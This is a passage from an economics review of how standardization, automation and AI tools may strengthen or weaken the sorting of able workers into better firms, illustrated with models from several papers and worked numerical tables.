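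The same fall in the gain weakens sorting less when sorting is already strong. A drop from 4 to 3 lowers the share only from 99% to 96%, while a drop from 1 to 0 lowers it from 75% to 50%.

The first row of the table could describe either a better technology or the original one when the abler workers have ability 3 instead of 2. Wider differences in ability can therefore strengthen sorting without any technical change. Sorting would also be stronger if tastes mattered half as much, because k would double and 90% of workers would be at a firm of their own rank, with the gain from sorting still at 1. A change in sorting alone therefore does not show that complementarity has changed.

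At the 75% benchmark, two worker-firm pairs produce an average of 4.75 in total, compared with 5 under perfect sorting. The loss is the same when employers correctly identify the abler of two workers three times in four, but in that case it comes from employers' mistakes. In the logit model, an abler worker at a lesser firm has given up 0.5 in pay for something they value more, so moving them to the better firm would raise output but leave them worse off.

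### What counts as more sorting

With two kinds of worker and two kinds of firm, one percentage describes how strongly the market sorts. With three kinds of each, it can be unclear which of two markets sorts more strongly. Suppose two markets match workers to firms by rank, except that the top two workers have swapped firms in the first and the bottom two have swapped in the second. Common statistics can rank these markets differently. In an example from Anderson and Smith, the types on one side are 1, 2 and 3 and those on the other are 0.5, 1.8 and 3. The correlation between partners' types is lower in the second market, which suggests weaker sorting, but the average gap between partners' types is also smaller, which suggests stronger sorting.

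Anderson and Smith therefore use an ordering called positive quadrant dependence. For any pair of cutoffs, one for ability and one for firm quality, they count the workers below the first who work at firms below the second. One market is more sorted than another if this count is at least as high for every pair of cutoffs. The more sorted market then has at least as high a correlation between ability and firm quality, and no greater average distance between partners, even if researchers rescale ability or firm quality. The ordering cannot rank some pairs of markets, such as the two with swapped workers.

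One might expect sorting to strengthen whenever the gain from sorting rises throughout the market. Anderson and Smith show that this is false, even without search costs or tastes. Their example has three workers and three firms:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from sorting the bottom two workers and bottom two firms | −7 | −6 |
| Gain from sorting the top two workers and bottom two firms | 8 | 9 |
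| Gain from sorting the bottom two workers and top two firms | 8 | 9 |
| Gain from sorting the top two workers and top two firms | −8 | −5 |
| Total output if the top two workers swap firms | 29 | 33 |
| Total output if the bottom two workers swap firms | 28 | 34 |

Matching by rank does the most harm at the top before the change and at the bottom after it. Although every gain has risen, the best arrangement has only switched from one swap to the other, and neither ranks above the other in the ordering.

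Anderson and Smith prove that higher gains everywhere cannot make a market less sorted in this sense. To guarantee that it becomes at least as sorted as before, they add a condition on how the gain varies within the market. In the simplest version, the gain from sorting must steadily rise or steadily fall as workers and firms get better. Looser versions allow the gain to change sign once along the way, provided its positive parts grow by proportionally more than its negative parts.

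For example, let output be xy − b(xy)², with ability x and firm quality y between 0 and 1. The cross-derivative is 1 − 4bxy, so complementarity is weakest where the ablest workers meet the best firms. Raising b lowers the cross-derivative and can only weaken sorting. But in a frictionless market, workers and firms still match by rank as long as b is below 0.25, because the cross-derivative is positive everywhere. At b = 0.4, it is negative wherever xy exceeds 0.625, and matching by rank no longer maximizes total output among the top workers and firms, although an abler worker still produces more than a less able one at every firm. Standardization at the best firms could act like a rise in b, and in a frictionless market it would change wages long before it changed who works where.

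Anderson and Smith also find that sorting is stronger where output depends mainly on the weaker partner, as in a process that is only as good as its worst step. They find that diminishing returns and mentoring weaken it. Mentoring does so because a learner who works with an able mentor becomes more productive later, which adds to the value of mixed pairs.

The ordering covers only workers who have jobs. Shi (2026), in *Measure Frictional Sorting*, points out that if everyone became less likely to find a match by the same proportion, fewer able workers would be at good firms, but the correlation among existing pairs would stay the same. Shi proposes an index that counts failures to match as well as poor matches. It is 0 under random matching and 1 under perfect sorting.

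Shi's index can also rank some markets that positive quadrant dependence cannot. If the top half of workers match at random with the top half of firms, and the bottom halves do the same, the index is 1/2. With thirds instead of halves, it is 2/3. Positive quadrant dependence cannot rank these two markets because more workers match with firms in their own half in the first, while the second separates the top and bottom thirds better.

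### Workers with several skills

Workers may be good at different things, which a single scale of ability leaves out. In *Multidimensional Sorting*, Boerma, Ottolini and Tsyvinski (2026) model workers who have several skills, such as cognitive and manual, and jobs that use those skills to different degrees. They show that any small technical change can be split into a part that changes pay without moving workers between jobs and a part that moves workers without changing the pay for each combination of skills.

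If a change alters the value of cognitive skill in manual jobs by as much as the value of manual skill in cognitive jobs, it is symmetric and affects only pay. One example is a technology that makes cognitive skill more productive in cognitive jobs and has no other effect. Another is a technology that raises all output by the same percentage. With only one skill, there are no such cross-effects, so every small change affects only pay. This is why weaker complementarity did not move any workers in the frictionless model with a single scale of ability.

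Workers change jobs when the cross-effects differ. Boerma and colleagues give the example of automation, which may make cognitive skill more valuable in manual jobs, because they now need some programming, and manual skill less valuable in cognitive jobs, because machines now do the manual tasks. Manual jobs then go to people with more cognitive skill than before, and cognitive jobs go to people with less manual skill.

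In the simplest case, there are two skills, output rises in proportion to each, and workers' skills are spread equally in all directions around the average. The reallocation is then a rotation. If a worker's skills are a point on a graph, the person who takes over that worker's job is at the same distance from the centre but at a slightly different angle. For a small change, the angle in radians is

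(change in the value of cognitive skill in manual jobs − change in the value of manual skill in cognitive jobs) / (s₁ + s₂),

where s₁ and s₂ measure how strongly each skill complements the jobs that use it. Suppose both equal 1. If the first value rises by 0.1 and the second falls by 0.1, the rotation is 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, and no worker's pay changes. If the first rises by 0.2 and the second stays the same, the rotation is just as large, but pay changes too, and people who are above average in both skills gain. Doubling s₁ and s₂ halves the rotation, because moving workers away from the jobs that suit them then costs more output.

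Boerma and colleagues also apply the model to US data on earnings and occupations. They simulate a technology that makes only cognitive skill more productive. In the simulation, people with strong cognitive skills replace people with more manual skill. The reward for extra manual skill rises for workers with high cognitive skill and falls for those with low cognitive skill. Their data distinguish occupations but not employers, so the simulation does not show whether able workers would move to better or worse firms within an occupation.

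When workers have several skills, sorting may be positive for one skill and negative for another. In Lindenlaub and Postel-Vinay's model, search eliminates sorting on a single scale, but workers with several skills still sort according to their relative strengths. Someone who is better than a colleague at everything tends to take a job that demands more of their strongest skill, but perhaps less of another.

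Lindenlaub and Postel-Vinay also simulate workers and jobs that differ in two dimensions and then fit a model with only one. Estimates from the simpler model sometimes show sorting where there is none or miss it where it exists. They also tend to overstate mismatch, because a worker who seems too able for a job on a single scale may have the particular skill the job requires.

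## How could a new technology make firms care less about ability?

Standardization could weaken sorting by making output depend less on who does the job. A barista who makes coffee by hand needs know-how, but an espresso machine makes much the same coffee whoever operates it. Fukui and colleagues use this contrast to introduce the "commoditization of labour". When Steinsson, one of the three economists, worked at McDonald's in the 1990s, salting the hamburger was the only part of making a meal that took real skill. Warehouse workers once had to remember where products were, and now follow directions from a handheld device. The economists also quote an account from retail logistics in which spoken instructions cut training from two or three weeks to two or three days.

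In the commoditization model, every task still needs a worker, but any worker can do the standardized ones. Automation instead replaces workers with machines in some tasks. It can lower wages by destroying jobs, while standardization can lower them by making workers easier to replace. Fukui and colleagues expect many workplaces to have some of both.

### From standardized tasks to lower pay

The model's formula for output is z^s·ω^(1−s), where z is the firm's technology, ω is how well the worker suits the job, and s is the share of tasks that are standardized. If one applicant's ω is four times another's, the better applicant produces 4^(1−s) times as much, which is twice as much when s is 0.5 but only 15% more when s is 0.9.

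A firm and an applicant learn ω when they meet. The firm can hire the applicant or keep the job open for someone better, and the applicant can keep looking too. They agree to a match if

z^s·ω^(1−s) ≥ value of further search to the worker + value of the vacant job to the firm,

with both values expressed per period. When s is high, the next applicant is unlikely to produce much more than this one, and the firm loses output while it waits. Fukui and colleagues prove that a firm with good technology becomes less selective as s rises, once s is high enough.

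Less selective firms fill their vacancies faster. A vacancy is then worth more to the firm, which puts it in a stronger position towards any particular worker. In the model, the average wage at a firm is

η·(output per worker) + (1 − η)·(worker's outside option) − η·(firm's outside option).

An outside option is what each side could expect without the other. Fukui and colleagues set η to 0.5. Suppose output is 100, the worker's outside option is 30 and the firm's is 20. The wage is then 55, which is the worker's 30 plus half of the remaining 50. If standardization raises output to 110 and the firm's outside option to 40, the wage falls to 50 and the worker's share of output drops from 55% to 45%.

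Standardization also benefits workers by making jobs easier to get, since standardized firms turn away fewer applicants. If all firms are alike and all standardize, this benefit fully protects the workers' share of output. If McDonald's threatens to replace an employee, the employee can threaten to leave for Burger King, where getting hired has become just as easy. The workers' share is likely to fall only if standardization is concentrated at the firms with the best technology.

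The model gives a reason to expect that concentration. Standardizing another task raises a worker's output only if the firm's technology (z) does the task better than the worker's know-how (ω) would. Firms with poor technology do better by relying on their workers. Above a certain level of z, firms standardize, and those with the best technology standardize the most tasks.

### What the calibration shows about large firms

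Fukui and colleagues use the model to explain why the pay advantage of large US firms over small ones has shrunk. They normalize s to 0.5 for every firm at the start and fit the model to firm sizes and pay in the 1980s. They then let firms pay to standardize further, setting the cost so that the share of total employment at firms with at least 10,000 employees rises by 4.3 percentage points, as it did between 1980 and 2023.

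| Firms with at least 10,000 employees | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Standardized share of tasks, s | Rises from 0.5 to about 0.63 |
| Output per worker | Rises by more than 25% |
| Wages | Fall by about 8% |
| Cost of hiring a worker | Falls by nearly 40% |
| Pay premium over the smallest firms | Falls from more than 50% to about 30% |

Smaller firms hardly change s. In the data, the premium at the largest firms fell from almost 60% in the 1980s to about 20% in the 2010s, and the model generates roughly half of that decline.

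A rival explanation for the growth of very large firms is that their technological lead has widened. Fukui and colleagues test this by widening the differences in z, with s held constant, until the largest firms gain the same 4.3 points of employment. The pay premium then rises substantially, because firms that want more workers without lowering their hiring standards have to pay more. This result supports standardization, since a successful explanation has to account for both the growth and the falling premium.

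The premium provides little evidence about sorting, however, because the estimates behind it separate what a firm pays from which workers it employs. They indicate that large firms now offer a given worker a smaller pay advantage, but they would be the same whether or not the most able workers had left those firms.

### Objections to the model

Kim (2026), in *Discussion of “The Commoditization of Labor”*, questions the model's reliance on durable jobs. A job is durable if it outlasts the worker, for instance because the firm has bought a machine that somebody must operate. If the job disappeared when the worker left, the firm would have no vacancy to fill, so it could not gain from filling vacancies easily.

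In an appendix, Fukui and colleagues examine this extreme, in which vacancies vanish almost at once. Standardization still lowers wages, but it now lowers output per worker by more, so workers' share of output rises. With the other parameters at their calibrated values, their formula implies that the share rises from 63% to 72% at a firm that moves from s = 0.5 to s = 0.63. They defend their assumption that jobs are durable by citing evidence that much hiring replaces people who have left. That evidence makes the extreme case implausible for much of the economy, but it does not show how durable the typical job is.

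Which firms are selective matters more for sorting. In the main model, firms with the very best technology set higher standards as z rises, because a good match adds more there and each job can hold only one worker. In the version where vacancies do not last, a firm gives up nothing by hiring anyone who produces more than their own outside option, so firms with better technology accept worse matches. Similarly, a good firm in Lindenlaub and Postel-Vinay's model has no reason to hold a place for someone better. Further standardization makes firms with good technology less selective in both versions, so this part of the argument is more robust than the conclusion about pay.

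Kim also points out that workers in the model never quit for another job or receive training. Workers might leave standardized jobs sooner, and replacing them may still be costly, which would reduce the firm's gains. The low-wage service industries that Fukui and colleagues have in mind have very high turnover.

The more serious gap is that nobody in this debate has directly measured standardization, s. Kim asks whether it has risen over time, particularly at large firms, and whether their pay premium has fallen most for workers in routine jobs. Better working conditions or new monitoring technology might also let large firms pay less. Diegmann, Müller and Schoefer (2026), in *Off the Labor Supply Curve*, suggest another possibility for Germany, where they find that pay does not rise with employer size within large firms. Such firms may pay more than they need to attract workers, and so have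 more applicants than jobs. They could then grow without raising pay, even if they had not standardized anything.

Fukui and colleagues' best evidence is on the cost of hiring. In surveys from 2022 and 2025 by the Society for Human Resource Management, the median cost per hire at firms with more than 5,000 employees was about a third of that at firms with fewer than 100. Fukui and colleagues separately estimate that each hire costs $71 in accommodation and food services and $199 in retail, compared with $732 in health care and social assistance.

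Hiring costs would be low where almost any applicant will do, but a large firm can also keep them low by spreading the cost of a recruitment department over many hires. The surveys cover only association members who chose to take part, so the sample is not representative. The figures also come only from recent years, so they cannot show that hiring at large firms became cheaper after 1980. A test using records from the freelance platform Upwork is a more direct check of whether employers treat workers as interchangeable, though one-off contracts differ from long-term jobs.

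### Extending the model to lasting ability

Workers in the commoditization model do not differ in ability. They draw a new ω each time they meet a firm, so someone who suits one job badly may suit the next one well. When the best firms lower their standards, they therefore accept worse matches rather than less able workers.

To apply the formula to sorting, one has to read ω as lasting ability, which a worker takes from firm to firm. Fukui and colleagues do not do this, and the calculations in the rest of this subsection are an extension of their model, not results from it. Suppose two workers have ω of 1 and 4, and two firms have z of 1 and 4. If both firms standardize the same share of tasks, the gain from sorting is

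(4^s − 1)(4^(1−s) − 1).

| Standardized share, s | Extra output from the abler worker at the better firm | Extra output from the abler worker at the other firm | Gain from sorting | Workers matched by rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 2.59 | 1.83 | 0.76 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% |
| 0.63 | 1.61 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 74% |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 60% |
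| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The entries are rounded. The last column uses the earlier logit scale, where a gain of 1 means that 75% of workers are at a firm of their own rank.

Every increase in s makes ability less valuable at both firms, but the gain from sorting rises until s reaches 0.5 and then falls. When s is 0, the firms' technology plays no part in production, so it does not matter who works where. As the firms begin to standardize, the difference between their technologies starts to matter, and ability loses value faster at the lesser firm than at the better one. After s passes 0.5, ability loses value faster at the better firm.

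The change from 0.5 to 0.63 barely affects sorting in this example. In a frictionless market, no worker would change firms because of it, since ability and firm quality remain complements for any s between 0 and 1.

The gain peaks at 0.5 because ability and firm quality are equally spread out. If the better firm's z is 16 instead of 4, moving from 0.5 to 0.63 raises the gain from 3 to about 3.17. If the abler worker's ω is 16 and the better firm's z is 4, the same move lowers it from 3 to about 2.5. Since the starting value of 0.5 is only a normalization, we can't tell from the calibration which side of the peak an actual economy is on.

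Heavy standardization need not weaken sorting if the best firms' technology improves at the same time. When the top firm's z rises from 4 to 16 at s = 0.9, the gain from placing the abler worker there rises from 0.37 to about 1.65, and 86% of workers are at a firm of their own rank. The abler worker still produces only 15% more than the other worker at any given firm, but that 15% applies to about 12 units of output at the top firm and 1 at the lesser firm.

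### When only the best firms standardize

The example changes considerably if the two firms standardize to different degrees, as they do in the calibration. The lesser firm has no reason to go beyond s = 0.5, because its less able worker would still produce 1 and an abler worker would produce less than the present 2. The better firm would benefit from going further, since a less able worker would produce more there and an abler one would produce no less.

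Suppose the lesser firm stays at 0.5 and only the better firm standardizes further. Extra ability is worth 4 − 4^s at the better firm and 1 at the lesser firm, so the gain from sorting is 3 − 4^s.

| Standardized share at the better firm | Gain from sorting | Workers matched by rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 75% |
| 0.63 | 0.61 | 66% |
| 0.79 | About 0 | 50% |
| 0.9 | −0.48 | 37% |
| 1 | −1.00 | 25% |

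Once the better firm has standardized about 79% of its tasks, the abler worker is worth more at the lesser firm, where know-how still matters. A frictionless market would then match the abler worker with the lesser firm (negative sorting). The better firm would still prefer the abler worker at the same wage, as long as some of its tasks were not standardized (s < 1).

This version is closer to the calibration, in which the largest firms standardize and the others hardly do. The same change in s produces a noticeable fall in sorting, from 75% to 66%, though this is not a forecast because the model still uses two arbitrary values of ability and firm quality. Sorting seems to depend more on whether a new technology spreads to all firms or stays with the best ones than on how far standardization goes on average.

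### Tasks that require less skill

AI could also make ability less important through simplification, which lowers the skill a task requires and so helps workers who fall short of the requirement. Althoff and Reichardt distinguish simplification from augmentation, which makes every worker more productive at a task by the same percentage, and from automation, in which a machine takes over the task.

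Althoff and Reichardt use long-running US records of people's skills, occupations and wages to estimate how much less productive workers are when their skills fall below a task's requirements. A worker who is one point below the requirement for a single skill, on a seven-point scale, is 4.3% less productive at that task than at one they are fully qualified for. If AI lowers the requirement by a point, this worker recovers the loss, while someone who already met the requirement gains nothing.

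In their model, skill also raises productivity in every task, so skilled workers would still produce more even if every task became easy enough for anyone to do. In the commoditization model, by contrast, a fully standardized job produces the same output whoever does it.

Simplification accounts for the fall in wage inequality that Althoff and Reichardt project. The ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to wages at the 10th falls by 13% if AI progress is slow and by 33% if it is rapid. With only augmentation and automation, inequality would rise slightly. Simplification on its own lowers average wages by about 3% in the moderate scenario, because people learn less from easier tasks. In that scenario, the wage ratio falls by 24%, or by 15% if less skilled workers find AI harder to adopt. These projections depend on language models' ratings of what AI can do in each task, which agree reasonably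 well with experts' assessments.

The model has no better or worse firms within an occupation, so it has to be extended again to cover sorting across firms. Suppose two firms offer the same kind of job, but the work requires a skill of 5 at the better firm and 4 at the other. A worker with a skill of 4 loses 4.3% of output at the better firm and nothing at the other, while a worker with a skill of 5 loses nothing at either. This is one reason to put the abler worker in the better firm, and it disappears if AI lowers the requirement by a point, whether at the better firm alone or at both. But if skill raises output by the same percentage everywhere, it still adds more units of output at the better firm, so that part of the gain from sorting remains.

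*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes a related case, expertise-leveling technology, which lets less expert workers do tasks that used to require someone else's expertise. Its example is the pulse oximeter, which measures the oxygen level in a patient's blood. A medical technician can now do alone what used to require one person to draw blood, another to analyse it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The technician's work usually becomes more valuable, while the experts' skill becomes less scarce. The experts may still gain overall if they can spend their time on harder cases.

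Acemoglu and colleagues separate levelling from automation, but they define automation differently from Fukui and colleagues. They imagine an AI tool that guides untrained people through aircraft maintenance, and they class it as automation even though a person still does the physical work. In the commoditization model, this would be standardization, because the job needs a worker but not a worker's know-how. The label matters less for sorting than whether output still depends on who does the job.

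Ride-hailing apps are a similar, real example, since they removed the need to know a city's streets. Employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the US rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their earnings fell relative to the national average. Acemoglu and colleagues think the apps probably explain both trends. The example shows how a technology can open an occupation to more people and lower the reward for expertise, but it doesn't show whether good firms came to care less about hiring good drivers.

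### Spending money to make a poor match work

A firm that hires an underqualified worker can invest to make up for the missing skill. *Composite Sorting* (Boerma, Tsyvinski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hospital that buys a robotic system to improve a surgeon's work, and cites a study in which surgical robots helped less skilled surgeons more than highly skilled ones.

In their model, output has one part that depends on the worker's skill and another that depends on the job's difficulty, minus a loss from mismatch that depends on the gap between the two. Apart from mismatch, more difficult jobs produce more and extra skill adds the same amount to output in any job, so only the loss from mismatch affects who should work where. This loss could shrink a lot without making ability any less valuable in general.

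Firms can make a fixed investment that lowers the cost of each unit of the gap. They invest more when the gap is larger, so the total cost, including the investment, rises less than proportionally with the gap. In one simple version, the total cost is twice the square root of the gap, so gaps of 1, 4 and 9 cost 2, 4 and 6.

This can reverse the best arrangement. Suppose two workers have skills of 0 and 9, and two jobs have difficulties of 9 and 25.

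| | Gaps between skill and difficulty | Total cost at a fixed 1 per unit | Total cost when firms can invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching by rank | 9 and 16 | 25 | 6 + 8 = 14 |
| Reverse pairing | 25 and 0 | 25 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

If each unit of the gap between a worker's skill and a job's difficulty has a fixed cost, two medium gaps are as good as one very large gap and one perfect match. When firms can invest, the large gap and perfect match are better. The less skilled worker then takes the harder job, with a great deal of support, and the more skilled worker takes the easier job, which fits their skill exactly.

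The result also depends on which workers and jobs are in the market. If the skills are 0 and 100 and the difficulties are 1 and 101, matching by rank costs 4 and the reverse pairing costs about 40, assuming overqualification costs as much as underqualification. In larger markets, some groups of workers and jobs match positively while others match negatively. Workers with the same skill may then be split between easy and difficult occupations, and people with very different skills may share an occupation. Boerma and colleagues call this mixture composite sorting.

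They prove that sorting becomes less positive as the cost of mismatch becomes more concave, that is, as large gaps become cheaper relative to small ones. A general fall in the price of support is not enough. In the example, if every investment cost a quarter as much, the cost of any mismatch would halve. Matching by rank would then cost 7 and the reverse pairing 5, and the best arrangement would stay the same. AI would weaken sorting in a frictionless market only if it were particularly good at helping people who are far from qualified.

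However, when search costs or personal tastes also affect who works where, cheaper support could weaken sorting even if it did not favour the least qualified workers, because a poor match between worker and firm would reduce output by less.

Boerma and colleagues fit their model to US earnings in 1980 and 2005, treating occupations as jobs. The rank correlation between workers and occupations rises from 0.45 to 0.49 in the model and from 0.42 to 0.53 in the data. They attribute the change to shifts in the mix of workers and jobs. Changes in jobs alone would have raised the correlation by 0.08, and changes in workers alone would have lowered it by 0.05. They do not estimate what happens when a technology reduces the losses from mismatch, and they have no information on whether the firms that employ these workers are good or bad.

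## When would automation make ability matter more to the best firms?

Standardization takes the worker's know-how out of a task, but most jobs combine several tasks. If a machine takes over only some of them, the worker has more time for the others. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, call this the focus mechanism. In their model, as in Kremer's O-ring model, the qualities of a job's tasks are multiplied together, so doing one task better raises the value of doing the rest well. Labour income can therefore rise when machines take over part of a job.

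In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can take more care over strategy. If strategy decides cases, the best law firms might want the best lawyers even more. But less able lawyers get the same help, so whether they do depends on how good the machine is.

### More time for fewer tasks

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the arithmetic of the model. A worker divides h hours equally among n tasks. The quality of each task is a·h/n, where a is ability, and output is all the qualities multiplied together. If a machine does k of the tasks at quality θ, the worker divides the same hours among the remaining n − k, and output becomes

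θ^k · [a·h/(n − k)]^(n−k).

The extra time can raise output even if the machine does its tasks worse than the worker did. If the machine takes over one task out of four, it needs to reach only about 42% of the worker's former quality for output to rise.

Automation makes a little extra ability add more output than before only if it multiplies total output by more than n/(n − k). Ability affects n tasks before automation and n − k afterwards, so the abler worker's percentage advantage shrinks, and output has to grow enough to more than offset this. If a machine takes over half the tasks, for example, output has to more than double.

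Extending the model to two workers and two firms shows the effect on sorting. Suppose the job has two tasks, each worker has two hours, and the workers' abilities are 1 and 2. At a firm of quality 1, they produce 1 and 4 without a machine, and 2θ and 4θ if a machine does one of the tasks at quality θ. At a firm of quality 2, they produce twice as much in both cases.

| Quality of the machine, θ | Less able worker's output at the lesser firm | Abler worker's output at the lesser firm | Gain from sorting if both firms automate | Gain from sorting if only the better firm automates |
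|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

A machine of quality 1.2 raises everyone's output but lowers the gain from sorting. The less able worker used to do the automated task at quality 1 and the abler worker at quality 2, so the machine helps the less able worker more. If the machine's quality is above 1.5, the time it frees is worth more when the abler worker uses it, and the better firm has more reason than before to outbid the other firm for that worker.

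In every row with a machine, the abler worker produces twice as much as the other, down from four times as much without one. An experiment comparing workers in percentage terms would show that the machine makes them more equal, even at a quality of 2, where the machine increases the gain from sorting.

The effect does not last if machines keep improving. A firm that automates both tasks produces θ² at the lesser quality level, whoever it employs. Ignoring machine costs, this is better than using the less able worker once θ passes 2, and better than using the abler one once θ passes 4, when ability becomes worth nothing in this job. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may automate several tasks at once even when machine quality improves smoothly, so the change could be abrupt.

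Imas expects firms to invest most in automating jobs with few tasks, because automating the last task saves the whole wage. Long-haul trucking is mostly driving, while management consulting includes research, data analysis, presentations and client meetings. The focus mechanism can therefore strengthen sorting more among consultants than among truck drivers.

The effect also depends on which tasks are automated. Gans describes work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson showing that when software does an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the harder problems remain and fewer people qualify for the job. If software instead took over the hardest part, more people could do the rest. To find out whether workers use the freed time to do their remaining tasks better, researchers would need records of how workers spent their time before and after automation, and of the quality of their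 work. Gans recommends collecting both.

### Specialists need good colleagues

Automation may also change how much able workers gain from each other. In Freund's model of team production, a worker's skill varies from task to task, and colleagues divide the tasks according to who is better at each. A worker with a weak colleague has to take on more tasks, including some they do slowly. This reduces output more when workers are more specialized, and not at all when each worker is equally good at every task. Talented workers lose the most output because they would otherwise produce the most.

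Team output then depends on talent in a way that penalizes mixed teams. One simple function with this property is

½(√x₁ + √x₂)²,

where x₁ and x₂ are the talents of two colleagues. If two workers have talent 1 and two have talent 4, teams of like talent produce 2 + 8 = 10, and mixed teams produce 4.5 each, or 9 in total. If talents simply added up, both arrangements would produce 10. Freund shows that greater specialization moves production away from the additive case and towards stronger complementarity between coworkers.

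Freund tests the theory on German records that link workers to their employers, treating each establishment as a team. The method estimates workers' talent from their wage histories, and complementarity from how pay varies with the talent of both the worker and their coworkers. In the June 2024 draft, estimated complementarity more than doubles between the mid-1980s and the 2010s, and coworker sorting also rises. In the December 2024 version, complementarity and sorting are both stronger in industries with complex tasks, such as architecture and chemicals, than in accommodation or furniture-making.

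Between 1985–1992 and 2010–2017, the share of wage variation that lies between establishments rose by 24 percentage points. Freund's December 2024 model predicts a rise of 21 points, with about 65% of that due to growing specialization. That is roughly 14 points, or a little under 60% of the observed rise. In the June draft, stronger complementarity accounted for only 40% of the observed rise, and the abstract of the 2025 version gives no figure, only "a significant share". The estimate depends on details of the model, and Freund presents the numbers more as an illustration of the theory than as precise estimates.

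The June draft also estimates that output per person was 1.8% lower in 1985–1992, and 2.2% lower in the 2010s, than it would have been with perfect coworker sorting. It estimates that the 2010s gap would have been more than twice as large if sorting had not increased.

All firms in Freund's model start out identical, so these results concern coworker sorting. They apply to the sorting of able workers into better firms only if good technology or management also makes a talented team more valuable, an effect the model does not include.

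The model also doesn't determine whether AI will make workers more or less specialized. Freund mentions information technology as a possible cause of growing specialization, because it shifted work from routine tasks to complex ones. AI could continue that shift. But if it lets an engineer do passable work in a colleague's field, people become less specialized in effect, and a weak colleague does less harm. Talented workers would then have less reason to work together.

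### When workers turn to AI for help

A worker's most important colleague may be the one who answers their questions. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) models firms in which workers try to solve problems and pass the ones they can't solve to a more knowledgeable "solver". A person's knowledge z, between 0 and 1, is the share of problems they can solve. Each request takes h units of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer, so one solver can support 1/[h(1 − z)] workers with knowledge z.

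If h is 0.5, a solver can support five workers who each solve 60% of problems, or ten who each solve 80%. Raising the solver's knowledge by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the first team's output and 1 to the second's. More able workers therefore end up with more able solvers. In this model firms have no technology of their own, so a better firm is one with a better solver.

Ide and Talamàs then add AI agents, which all have the same knowledge. They assume computing power is plentiful, so human time limits how much people and AI can do together. Autonomous agents can do anything a person with the same knowledge can, including working on problems alone, while non-autonomous agents can only give advice.

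In Ide and Talamàs's illustrative examples, h is 0.5 and people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Solving the model for this case shows that, before AI, people with knowledge below about 0.76 are workers and the rest are solvers. A worker with knowledge of 0.4 gets help from a solver with knowledge of 0.92.

Suppose autonomous agents arrive with knowledge of 0.425. Ide and Talamàs call this "basic AI" because it has the knowledge of a worker rather than a solver. Everyone with knowledge above 0.70 now supports AI agents instead of people. Some former workers become solvers, and the worker with knowledge of 0.4 has to rely on a solver with knowledge of only 0.69.

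Among firms that employ only people, abler workers are still matched with abler solvers. But the best solvers no longer have human workers, so fairly able workers who used to belong to top firms have lost their places there. The few people who remain in those firms direct the work, and in this case their ability matters more to the best firms. They are the most knowledgeable of all, and their pay rises.

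If the autonomous agents have knowledge of 0.85, they can also act as solvers for the least knowledgeable workers. Workers with knowledge below about 0.19 then get better help than before, while more knowledgeable workers get worse help because the best human solvers are again busy with AI agents.

By contrast, AI that can only give advice removes sorting among the workers who rely on it. Some computing power lies idle, so advice is free, and a worker who relies on it succeeds as often as the AI would, whatever their own knowledge. When the AI's knowledge is 0.85, about 73% of people work this way. They all produce and earn the same, so no firm gains by choosing the abler ones. People with more knowledge than this group still match with human solvers by rank.

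The same example gives the following pay for the people at the two extremes, where 1 is the value of a solved problem:

| | Pay of the least knowledgeable person | Pay of the most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Autonomous AI, knowledge 0.425 | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Autonomous AI, knowledge 0.85 | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advice only, knowledge 0.425 | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advice only, knowledge 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.24 |

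Ide and Talamàs prove that total output is always higher with autonomous AI than with AI that only gives advice, although the least knowledgeable people do better with the second kind. They note that most applications fall between these extremes. They also cite research finding that junior analysts at investment banks work less closely with senior partners as AI takes over some of their tasks. They see this as an early sign of the reorganization they predict, but describe the evidence as anecdotal.

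In his lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Autor (2026) calls the model formally elegant but "profoundly reductive". People in the model differ only in knowledge, and the only reason to have colleagues is to ask them for help. The result that advice makes ability irrelevant also depends on workers knowing when they need help and using the answer correctly. If more able workers were better at either, they would keep an advantage.

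### Sorting on different strengths

A technology can also change which workers the best firms want without changing how much they want them. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) models a job with two tasks, in which output is the square root of the product of the worker's two skills. Workers hand a task to the machine only if the machine does it better. The time spent on each task is fixed, so automating one does not free time for the other.

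Suppose one worker has skills of 9 and 1 at two tasks and produces 3, while another has skills of 1 and 4 and produces 2. An AI tool with a skill of 4 at the first task doesn't help the first worker, but it doubles the second worker's output to 4. The better of two firms would therefore prefer the first worker before the tool arrives and the second worker afterward. If the firms' qualities are 1 and 2 and multiply output, matching the more productive worker with the better firm yields 1 more unit of total output than the reverse match, both before and after.

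Both workers should change firms, although sorting is as valuable as before. If ability is measured on a single scale, the technology has changed what counts as ability, so researchers who kept using the old ranking of workers would conclude that positive sorting had turned negative.

If the tool does the second task instead, again with a skill of 4, the first worker's output doubles to 6 and the second worker's stays at 2. The gain from sorting then rises from 1 to 4. AI of the same quality can reverse the ranking of two workers or widen the gap between them, depending on which task it does.

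The ranking is more stable when the same people are good at both tasks. Suppose one worker has skills of 9 and 36 and produces 18, while the other has skills of 1 and 4 and produces 2. As AI improves at the first task, the gap between them changes as follows:

| AI skill at the first task | Less able worker's output | Abler worker's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 18 | 16 |
| 9 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
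| 25 | 10 | 30 | 20 |

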